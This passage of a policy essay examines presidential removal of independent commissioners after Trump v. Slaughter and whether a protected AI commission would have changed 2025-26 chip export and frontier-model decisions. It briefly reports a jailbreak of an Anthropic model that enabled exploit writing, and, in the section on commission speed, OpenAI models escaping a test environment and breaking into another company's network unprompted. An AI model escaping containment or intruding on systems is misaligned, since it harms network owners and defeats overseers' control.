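The NRC, Senator Graham's model for AI licensing, had a statute that allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for cause. On June 13, 2025, a year before *Slaughter*, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat he had appointed in 2020. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the email dismissing him gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that Hanson was the first commissioner a President had fired since the agency began work in 1975.

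Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed a series of executive orders to promote nuclear power, including one that directed a significant reorganisation of the NRC, according to the news site NOTUS. The administration blamed the agency for approving too few commercial reactors in recent decades. AI was another reason, as Trump calls new reactors a key to powering AI development (Behr, 2025, *White House fires NRC commissioner*).

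Trump issued these orders while Hanson was still in office, and removal protection did not stop him. At most, it might have given the commissioners more confidence to object. After June 13, the remaining members knew the President was willing to fire them.

Richard Meserve, a former chair of the NRC, warned that people would now ask whether political considerations had "infected" its safety decisions. He added that the agency had to meet tight new deadlines while losing staff, according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*. The NRC said it could continue with fewer than five members. It needs three for a quorum, and Martucci (2025) reported in *Trump's NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike* that a second seat would become vacant within weeks unless the Senate acted on the chairman's renomination.

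Criticism came from supporters of nuclear power as well as opponents. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that promotes nuclear technology, said that arbitrary removals create "regulatory uncertainty" and could delay new reactors. Even *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, a sceptical article from the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that real independence encourages business investment by making regulation more predictable. A company that spends years on a reactor design, or on an AI data centre, may care more that the rules last than that they are lenient this year.

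It is much harder to say whether the firing changed any safety decision. The warnings of June 2025 were predictions. If the NRC now approves reactors faster, the cause could be the deadlines, the reorganisation, better applications or commissioners' fear of dismissal, and faster approvals are not necessarily less safe. The damage to trust is easier to establish, because an outsider can no longer easily tell a sound approval from one that a commissioner gave to keep the job.

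### The FTC without its Democrats

Ahlman writes in *Congress Fails to Fight as Trump Destroys Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, had for years defended the Robinson-Patman Act, a law against some kinds of price discrimination. After the administration moved to take control of the agency, Meador voted to drop a case against Pepsi under that act. Ahlman also says that under its chair, Andrew Ferguson, the commission openly used merger approvals and enforcement to reward or punish companies.

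Ahlman wrote this for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate power. There is little evidence of a general change. A commissioner can support a law and still think a particular case is weak, so Meador's vote does not prove that he feared dismissal. Trump's two Republican commissioners may also have shared many of his views from the start.

Even with job security, the two Democrats could have been outvoted by the three Republicans on a full commission. But after the third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, left for another post, two Democrats could have blocked a decision with a tied vote. They could also have published dissents. Feinstein and Hemel describe a theory that minority-party members alert Congress to problems at an agency, because they see what it is doing and have a reason to object. With both Democrats gone, the commission had no minority-party members to do this.

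Days after *Slaughter*, the FTC released a policy statement on AI. The commission asserted that its general power over unfair and deceptive practices could override some state AI laws, but acknowledged that its statute does not expressly say so. Branch (2026) explains in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC had usually left stronger state protections in place, and that the new position closely follows the President's AI agenda. Branch sees the statement as an early sign that at-will removal is changing the agency, but says it may reflect only the current administration's view of the FTC's powers.

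The timing suggests a connection with the ruling but doesn't prove one, because the remaining members had already been working under the threat of dismissal for months. A Republican majority with full job security might have issued the same statement. A case in which commissioners reversed a position after the White House objected would be better evidence.

The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) calls the policy consequences of *Slaughter* mixed and potentially troubling, but says it is a benefit that the President can now oversee commissions' rules as he does other agencies' rules.

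### Protection from the regulated companies

Job security does not keep a commissioner at a distance from industry, as William Humphrey showed. Braden (2026) reports in *Quo Vadis—Federal Trade Commission?* that Humphrey had vowed to approve only actions that would "help business help itself". Braden, a retired federal judge who wants to move the FTC into the Justice Department, has little sympathy for Humphrey or his agency. Humphrey may have sincerely believed in this approach rather than been captured by industry.

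Datla and Revesz recount that by the 1960s it was clear that commissions suffered from capture much as executive agencies did. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington had already attributed Congress's attacks on the Interstate Commerce Commission to the commission's capture by the railroads it regulated. Some reformers concluded that the President should have more control over commissions, to bring them back into line with the public interest.

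Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) treats capture as a design problem of its own. In Datla and Revesz's summary, Barkow links the 2008 financial crisis partly to regulators influenced by the firms they supervised, and recommends paying more attention to an agency's source of funding, its leaders' required qualifications and the other bodies it must consult. For an AI commission, a steady income might make it harder for developers to have its budget cut, and a duty to consult national-security agencies would bring in experts who did not depend on the developers. These proposals are sensible but rest on an analysis of how capture happens, and do not show how much each safeguard reduces it.

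The number of people who move between regulators and companies can't show whether industry has captured an agency. A commissioner who hopes for a job with a developer has a reason to treat it gently, but one who wants to impress future employers could also do so by bringing difficult cases and winning them. People who come from industry may also understand its technology better than anyone else the agency can hire. Comparing how the same official treated a future employer and its competitors would be more informative. Removal protection doesn't change these incentives, because a commissioner with a fixed term still has to find another job when it ends.

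A regulator's independence from politicians might depend on close ties with industry. Hanretty and Koop discuss earlier work by the political scientist Martino Maggetti, who found that European regulators were more independent of politicians in economies where business and government cooperate closely. He had expected the opposite. One explanation is that industry's support makes it easier for a regulator to defy ministers. If so, a commission could score well on independence from the government because the companies it regulates are protecting it.

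At-will removal gives industry another way to apply pressure. A company that once had to persuade three commissioners can now try to persuade the President to replace them. A President who wants strict regulation can use the same power to dismiss a commissioner who is too close to industry. For AI, the effect depends largely on how close the President is to the companies, and Branch notes that many of the largest technology firms and their executives have become more active in national politics.

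## What would independence change in compute oversight?

Officials whom the President can fire made all the main federal decisions on AI chips and frontier models in 2025 and 2026. The table lists five of them, with a judgement of what could have changed under a protected commission, whose members the President could remove only for cause. Congress can't create such a commission for this work after *Slaughter*, but the comparison still separates problems caused by presidential control from those that would have arisen anyway.

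| Decision | Who decided | Legal basis | What a protected commission could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the AI diffusion rule, 2025 | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Delay of about a year, if it had controlled exports |
| Allowing H20 and H200 chip sales to China, 2025–26 | President Trump and BIS | The same act | Little, since these sales would probably stay with the President |
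| Restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | The same act, read in a new way | A lot, but only if Congress had also limited the export power |
| Limiting the release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | White House, by request | No formal order | A decision with reasons and an appeal |
| Reviewing frontier models before release, from June 2026 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and others | Executive Order 14409 | Public standards, though not public tests |

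### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, days before it left office. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and added controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

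A protected commission would probably have kept the rule for longer. Judging by the older commissions, Trump would have waited a little over a year for a majority, until early 2026. Whether that would have been better depends on one's view of the rule, since the delay would have meant a year of tighter control over where chips went, under a policy that voters had arguably just rejected.

Commerce also stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but did not formally rescind most of it until November 19, 2026. During those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts still mattered, because some repeated or reinforced older guidance. A commission could have been just as slow. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review, so outsiders had little means of forcing Commerce to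 complete the rescission. Congress could remove that exemption without giving officials more protection from removal.

### Chip sales to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the US export limits for China. The administration still halted H20 sales in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the resumed sales. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the United States, according to a Roll Call article carried by ArcaMax.

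BIS then wrote a matching rule, under which it considered H200 applications case by case from January 2026 instead of presuming it would deny them. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, as reported in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

The payments raise legal problems because the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. They also give officials a reason, unrelated to safety, to approve a sale. Commissioners protected from removal could have refused to take the money into account.

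There is some evidence of pressure inside BIS. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Kessler also reportedly held back additions to the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with China. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) puts the backlog at more than 100 companies that an interagency committee had approved for listing. Neither report describes an instruction from Trump, although an official who shares the President's aims may not need one. On a commission, someone in Kessler's position would have needed other members' votes to change the policy, but could still have pressured the staff.

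In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export act to publish BIS's licence records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

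Over 30% of the chips approved for China were for companies on that list. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this was the share of chips sent, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)), and Kessler testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Deliveries picked up later. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in its third quarter, and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

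Beijing was part of the reason few chips reached China. It required its own import licences and made Chinese companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A stricter American regulator would therefore have reduced the number of chips reaching China by much less than the approvals suggest.

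American policy tightened abruptly in mid-November. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whom news reports describe as a suspected spy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that this executive used to lead Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Within days of Huang's resignation, BIS issued a rule on remote access, which means using chips in another country over the internet. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and treated its release as a sign of the affair's influence.

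Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power, or roughly 760 H200s, in one data centre or in several that work together. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

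Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, once Trump had vouched for him, according to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. Members of both parties called for firmer limits. By December 3, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*):

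- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

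Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. The head of one advocacy group that favours the measures gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of becoming law, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that also funds the military.

Lawmakers who distrusted BIS thus chose to limit what it may approve rather than make it independent. A fixed ban on Blackwell sales binds Kessler and any successor, whoever can fire them. The 30-day review is weaker because Mast modelled it on the review of arms sales, which Congress can normally block only with a resolution that the President can veto.

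### The order to Anthropic

According to reports described by Lau and colleagues, the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily. He refused, arguing that the flaw was narrow, and on June 12 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them.

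The government had a serious matter to investigate. Researchers had reportedly found that the jailbreak let the model discover unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it.

Lutnick's order had a less secure legal basis. He cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Mayer Brown calls two of his steps novel. He treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered its weights or source code, and he treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between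 2009 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said that might be impossible. On June 26 Commerce let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the order. The models became available again on July 1, though Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

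Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Wilf-Townsend recounts that in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's contract terms, and that a federal court had blocked the move. Nothing public proves that this dispute influenced Lutnick, and the jailbreak report and Amodei's refusal are enough to explain the order. But Commerce had published no standard for checking whether it would have treated another developer the same way.

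A protected commission would have had to vote. Its members could have ignored a call from a cabinet secretary without risking their jobs, and a dissenter could have asked in writing why the order covered only one company. The commission might still have suspended the models, perhaps more narrowly.

Yet a commission alone would not have prevented this order, because Lutnick used export law. If Congress let a commission license models but left the export act unchanged, the President's officials could still shut down a model the commission had approved. To prevent that, Congress would need to state that the act does not cover ordinary use of a model hosted in the United States, or require the commission's consent before officials use the act to shut down a model. The first limit would have helped Anthropic even without a commission.

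### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

OpenAI received no such order, but the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which it had not planned to do. After consulting the President's offices for science policy and cybersecurity, OpenAI released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI publicly called the limited release a "short-term step", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a leaked memo that it was not the company's preferred method.

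The request was only formally voluntary, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had refused a comparable one and lost its two best models within hours. Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive given the safety issues officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. But a court can do little about a request, because there is no order to overturn and no official reason to review.

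It is hard to say whether the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic unequally. OpenAI showed officials its models before launch and accepted their terms, while Anthropic had already launched and declined to withdraw. That difference could justify a harsher response to Anthropic, although Anthropic had also briefed the government for two months beforehand.

A commission could have replaced the request with a written decision, made by a deadline and open to appeal. But most of that gain would come from the procedure in its statute rather than its members' protection from removal. Independent commissioners could also make informal requests, and a developer that needed its next licence from them would find it hard to refuse.

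Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, was supposed to create a regular process for such reviews. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

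The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. That sentence does not restrict officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later Lutnick used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement. The order also says it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

Many details of the framework remained secret. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it applied, which laws it relied on, who made the decisions and how a company could appeal (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

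Some of this secrecy makes sense, because publishing detailed tests of a model's hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. A protected commission would probably have left those tests to the NSA. But it could have published its deadlines, the kinds of finding that lead to a restriction, and the number of models it had reviewed. The administration could publish these too, but a President can withdraw an executive order at any time, while a commission would have to vote to change its rules.

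### Which powers could a commission hold?

A commission is best suited to powers over activity inside the United States. It could collect reports on data centres, license training runs above a compute threshold and inspect sites to check the reports. These decisions come up repeatedly and raise similar questions for every developer, so the commission could build precedents that companies and courts could hold it to.

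An independent AI commission would be poorly suited to controlling chip exports to China. Officials weigh those exports against tariffs, military concerns and the current trade truce, and the commission would be responsible only for AI. Controls on chipmaking machines also depend on allies, since the leading suppliers include the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their rules with US controls, and the State Department or the White House would have to persuade them. The President would probably also keep control of emergencies, at least for the first few days. Wilf-Townsend, who favours more political insulation for AI regulation, thinks the government is unlikely to hand its national-security reviews of AI to outsiders and that doing so would be unwise.

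Remote access can be both a domestic and a foreign matter. Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary rents a data centre in Texas for a large training run. The commission would want to know about the run, and BIS about the customer. They could share one set of reports, but the statute would have to specify which agency prevails if they disagree. If BIS always prevailed, the President could take over much of the commission's work through BIS, because nearly every frontier developer has foreign users and employees. The commission's independence would then depend about as much on the line between domestic and foreign matters as on its members' tenure.

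If Congress had divided the work this way, the commission would have made the decision on GPT-5.6 and run the public part of the review framework. With a limit on the export power, it would also have handled the Anthropic case. It would have had no authority over the diffusion rule or the sales to China, which involved far more hardware.

### The case for independence

Supporters of independence can point to the small number of frontier developers. These companies compete for the same customers and government contracts, so an order that takes one company's best model offline for more than two weeks helps all its rivals. Wilf-Townsend argues that officials who oversee such an industry will be strongly tempted to play favourites and make deals. A company could use its market power to buy political influence, and use that influence to gain more market power. Commissioners who can't be fired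 at will have less reason to take part in such deals.

Opponents can reply that clear rules and access to the courts are what secure equal treatment, and that a published standard and a right of appeal would have helped Anthropic even with Lutnick in charge. This is largely true when an official harms a company, because the company will sue. It is much less true of favours, which the developer receiving them will not challenge. Removal protection is therefore most valuable for decisions that rarely reach the courts.

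A commission would also be more likely to explain its decisions. It would have to vote on a written decision, and members who disagreed could publish their reasons. Congress could also require written reasons from the Commerce Secretary, and probably should whether or not it creates a commission. But those reasons are less informative if the President made the choice and the Secretary had to defend it. After the order to Anthropic, the public had to decide whether to believe the government, which had not disclosed its evidence, or the company, which had an obvious interest in its denial. A dissent from someone who had seen the evidence would have helped the public judge.

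Finally, independence could make rules last longer, which would help companies that plan data centres years ahead. The usual reply is that long-lasting rules also preserve mistakes, a particular danger in a field that changes as fast as AI. If a commission had set a poor compute threshold in 2025, a new majority might have taken until 2026 to correct it.

Supporters of independence can make a better argument from policy on chips for China than from elections. Under a single President, that policy tightened, loosened twice and tightened again in under two years. Some of these changes may have been wise, but a company could not have predicted them from the law. A commission that needed a majority for each change would probably have made fewer of them.

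### The case against

The main objection to independence is that voters should be able to replace whoever decides how much risk to accept from frontier AI, which may affect the country's security and most people's jobs. The response to the Huang affair in November 2026 supports this view. After the affair drew attention to chip smuggling, BIS released its delayed rule within days, and lawmakers knew which officials to question. Commissioners with secure terms could have ignored the uproar.

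Supporters of a commission can answer that voters can't judge decisions they don't know about. Lutnick's order to Anthropic was a private letter, and the licence figures became public only because a committee chairman chose to release them, months after the approvals. Scandals are also an unreliable way to hold officials to account, since BIS could have issued the same rule before anyone had heard of Huang's personal life. These are strong arguments for disclosure, but they don't show that an unelected body should have the last word on how much danger the public must accept. It would be better for Congress to set that level in the statute and leave a commission to apply it.

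A second concern is that a commission may act too slowly. Senator Mark Warner's office describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. In such a case, officials may have only hours to act. A commission may lack a quorum, or its members may want more evidence than there is time to gather.

Congress could reduce the delay by letting the chair suspend a model for a few days without a commission vote, after which the suspension would lapse unless a majority renewed it. The time limit matters because a suspension can be slow to undo. The June order took effect immediately, but the government needed 14 days to restore partial access and 18 to lift the restrictions. A mistaken shutdown would also harm people, especially those who use the models to defend their networks. Under this rule, a commission could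 act nearly as fast as a cabinet secretary in the first hours, though a President would still be better placed to coordinate the wider response.

Independence would make coordination harder. The NSA has the classified tests, other agencies know which foreign groups are attacking American networks, and the President can order all of them to cooperate with Commerce. An independent commission would have to ask for their cooperation, and security officials might hesitate to share intelligence with members whom the President did not choose and could not dismiss. The difficulty is manageable, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled classified material throughout its years of independence.

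But presidential control has not produced good coordination so far. In the first weeks of the new policy, the Treasury Secretary took a leading role, the Commerce Secretary signed the orders, White House offices negotiated with OpenAI, and the NSA was in charge of the tests. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the requirements for approval were secret "even to the administration itself", as Lau and colleagues report. The senators had to ask which officials were responsible. A single agency with a clear mandate would be an improvement, but that agency could just as well be an office inside Commerce.

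The last drawback is the risk of capture. A commission that regulated only AI would deal mostly with a handful of developers, cloud companies and chip designers, which would know exactly whom to lobby. The President hears from those companies too, but also from generals, voters and banks worried about cyberattacks. The record of older commissions gives little reason to expect that protecting commissioners from removal would prevent capture.

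Still, companies can lobby a White House too. Senator Jim Banks told Huang in December that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill, which Congress dropped from the 2025 defence package. The White House had backed Nvidia, according to Faisal. A commission would have a modest advantage, because members from outside the President's party would be watching how a company won its votes.

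## What safeguards can Congress still give members who can be fired?

Members from outside the President's party can watch how a company wins commission votes only while they hold seats. Congress can no longer forbid the President to dismiss them, but it can discourage dismissals and limit what the remaining members may do afterwards. Limiting the remaining members is the stronger safeguard but also the riskier one, because a President who dislikes regulation may be happy with a commission that cannot act.

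### Control without firing anyone

Long before *Slaughter*, Presidents could steer commissions without firing anyone. At many commissions the President picks the chair, who usually directs the staff and decides what comes to a vote. The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when President Trump took office in January 2025. He named a new chair on his first day. The old chair resigned a few weeks later, which the Supreme Court describes as customary, so the Democrats lost their majority before Trump fired any of them.

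The President also proposes the commission's budget to Congress, and the Justice Department, which he controls, handles much of the government's litigation.

On February 18, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), which brought commissions under much closer White House supervision. It requires them to send every significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, before publishing it. Cabinet departments already had to do this under a 1993 order.

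The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets performance standards for the heads of commissions and reports to the President on how well they meet them. The director also checks the commissions' spending against the President's priorities and may block spending on particular activities where the law allows. Each commission must appoint a White House liaison, and its chair must regularly consult OMB and two White House policy councils.

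The section on legal interpretation probably limits a commission's independence the most. When the President or the Attorney General adopts a reading of a law, it binds every employee of the executive branch, and none of them may argue for a different one in a regulation or in court without permission. If the Attorney General decided that fine-tuning a model is not a "training run", an AI commission would have to write its rules that way even if all five members disagreed. A judge would still interpret the statute independently under *Loper Bright*, but might never hear what the commission's experts thought.

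The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. It came sixteen months before *Slaughter*, when a commissioner who refused to comply still had some legal claim to stay in office, but the President can now fire any commissioner who refuses.

White House review can be useful, for instance if it reveals that a commission's compute threshold conflicts with BIS's export rules. But it could also delay a rule until a favoured company had finished its training run. Congress probably can't exempt a commission from the President's supervision, since under *Slaughter* its members are his subordinates, but it has more freedom to regulate how agencies work. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies.

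### Money, records and deadlines

Congress can give a commission income outside the yearly budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap set by statute. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), rejecting lenders' argument that it bypassed Congress's control of spending. The Court held that a law need only identify a source of public money and the purposes it may serve. Congress could therefore fund an AI commission from a charge on large data centres, if the statute clearly authorised the charge.

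This arrangement protects a commission from the yearly budget process better than from the President. The bureau receives only what its director requests. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who headed OMB and was also the bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. Congress could prevent this by having the Treasury pay an AI commission a fixed sum automatically and by barring OMB from restricting how the commission spends it. But the President's chosen chair could still leave the money unspent. A later Congress could also cut the sum, as it did in 2025 when it lowered the bureau's cap by almost half.

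The statute could make White House pressure easier to see by requiring members and senior staff to record every message from the White House about a licence, an investigation or a rule, and to publish the record within ten days. There is some precedent. In formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act restricts private contacts between decision-makers and interested people outside the agency, and a federal appeals court held in 1993 that the President and his staff count as outsiders. After *Slaughter*, the government could argue that the President is not an outsider at an agency he controls.

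After a President fires two commissioners, the other three may do what the President wants without receiving any instruction that a log could record. Branch expects presidential influence on the FTC to appear gradually, in its enforcement priorities and the positions it takes in court, with few open declarations of loyalty. For rules, publishing the draft the commission sent to the White House next to the version that came back would be more useful than a log. The Clean Air Act already requires the Environmental Protection Agency to put such drafts on the public record.

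Congress can guard against delay by setting deadlines for the commission's decisions. Courts can order an agency to take an action that it has unlawfully withheld, but only if the law requires that specific action. A developer could enforce a duty to "decide each licence application within 90 days", but nobody could enforce a duty as broad as "monitor frontier AI". The judge can require a decision but cannot choose the outcome, so a deadline does little to stop a President who wants a quick approval for a favoured company. A deadline also fails if the commission has too few members to vote.

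### Making a firing costly

Nielson and Walker (2023), in *Congress's Anti-Removal Power*, argue that Congress can discourage firings without forbidding them. The Senate may reject a replacement, which gives a President reason to hesitate before dismissing the incumbent. Alexander Hamilton called this effect a "silent operation". James Madison, who opposed any statutory limit on removal, also expected Congress to make an unjustified dismissal politically damaging for the President.

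Their main examples are offices where the President must explain a removal but does not need a particular reason. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, has only this protection, and apparently no President had removed one in more than 150 years. After his election in 1980, Ronald Reagan tried to replace all the inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. The Senate refused to confirm successors until he renominated five of the people he had dismissed. In the next four decades, Presidents removed a confirmed inspector general only three times.

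This record looked much weaker after January 2025. Congress had strengthened the law in December 2022 by requiring the President to give 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" before removing an inspector general. Four days after returning to office, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general at once without giving that notice. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but would not reinstate anyone, because the President could give notice and fire them again a month later. Whether a requirement to give reasons deters firings therefore depends mostly on whether the President fears the publicity.

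The rule is still worth having, partly because it is legally safe. Nielson and Walker note that the Supreme Court has twice accepted that Congress may require the President to give reasons for a removal. But the statute should require detailed reasons. Trump's reference to his priorities when he fired the FTC's Democrats would satisfy a loosely written requirement. A stricter one could make the President identify any pending licence or investigation that a dismissed AI commissioner was working on. Congress can't go much further, because if judges could reject a reason as inadequate, the rule would amount to for-cause protection.

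The Senate's power to refuse a replacement constrains the President only if the President wants one. A President with three loyal members on a five-member commission may prefer to leave the other two seats empty. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Wall Street Regulators Set to Enter Rare GOP-Only Era* reports that the departure of the SEC's last Democrat would leave only Republicans at both the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and that new Democratic nominees were unlikely soon. By July 2026 the CFTC had one commissioner and four vacancies. The White House told Senate leaders that Democrats had blocked its nominees, according to The Block's *White House defends Trump's regulatory appointments as CFTC vacancies complicate crypto bill* (2026).

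Senators also have to be willing to reject nominees. Ahlman complains that members of both parties easily advanced a Republican's renomination to the board that regulates railroads, even though withholding consent was one of the few checks they had left. Nielson and Walker suggest raising the number of votes needed to end debate on a nominee, but a simple majority of senators could lower it again.

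The same tactic works against a party cap, because a cap does not require the President to fill the other party's seats. In recent decades, caps brought genuine opponents onto commissions when Presidents nominated people for those seats. Regulated companies can also help keep the seats empty. Bloomberg Government reports that crypto groups successfully lobbied the Senate to drop a vote on another term for Caroline Crenshaw, a Democratic SEC commissioner.

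Even before *Slaughter*, *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* argued that a party cap combined with for-cause protection probably went too far under the Court's recent reasoning. Officials with executive power can no longer have both, which may make a cap alone easier to defend. But a cap still narrows the President's choice of subordinates, and the official summary of *Slaughter* says that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". A law that forced the President to fill the minority seats would be more vulnerable to this objection than one that let him leave them vacant.

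### Four votes out of five

Under the traditional rule, a quorum is a majority of all of a commission's members, and a majority of those present decides. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips 2026) examined 76 federal commissions and found that almost half have no quorum or voting rule in their statutes. Those commissions often adopt their own rules that let them keep working through vacancies.

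*Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum* (2025), a law firm note, explains that the FTC's statute does not set a quorum either. The agency has relied on its own rule instead, and such rules may be open to challenge. Under the traditional principles, a body can set its own quorum only if a statute explicitly allows it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quorum Losses at Federal Commissions* (2026). But Bednar and Phillips found that courts apply those principles to agencies inconsistently. An AI bill should therefore set the quorum itself.

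A supermajority rule goes further by requiring more than a simple majority. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the President's party and two from the other, and its statute requires four votes for any rule or licence. If the President fires both minority members for refusing to license a developer he favours, the three remaining members can't issue the licence even if they all vote yes.

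The result depends on whether the statute fixes the number of votes or sets a share of the members in office:

| Voting rule | Votes needed with five members | Votes needed with three left | Can the three act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of sitting members | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Two-thirds of sitting members | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Four votes, however many members sit | 4 | 4 | No |
| Majority of sitting members, but both parties must have a member in office | 3 | No number is enough | No |

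The two-thirds rule looks as strict as the four-vote rule before the firings, but it becomes much easier to satisfy after them. The last rule gives the minority a weaker role from the start, because its members can hear the arguments and publish dissents, but three votes can still defeat them.

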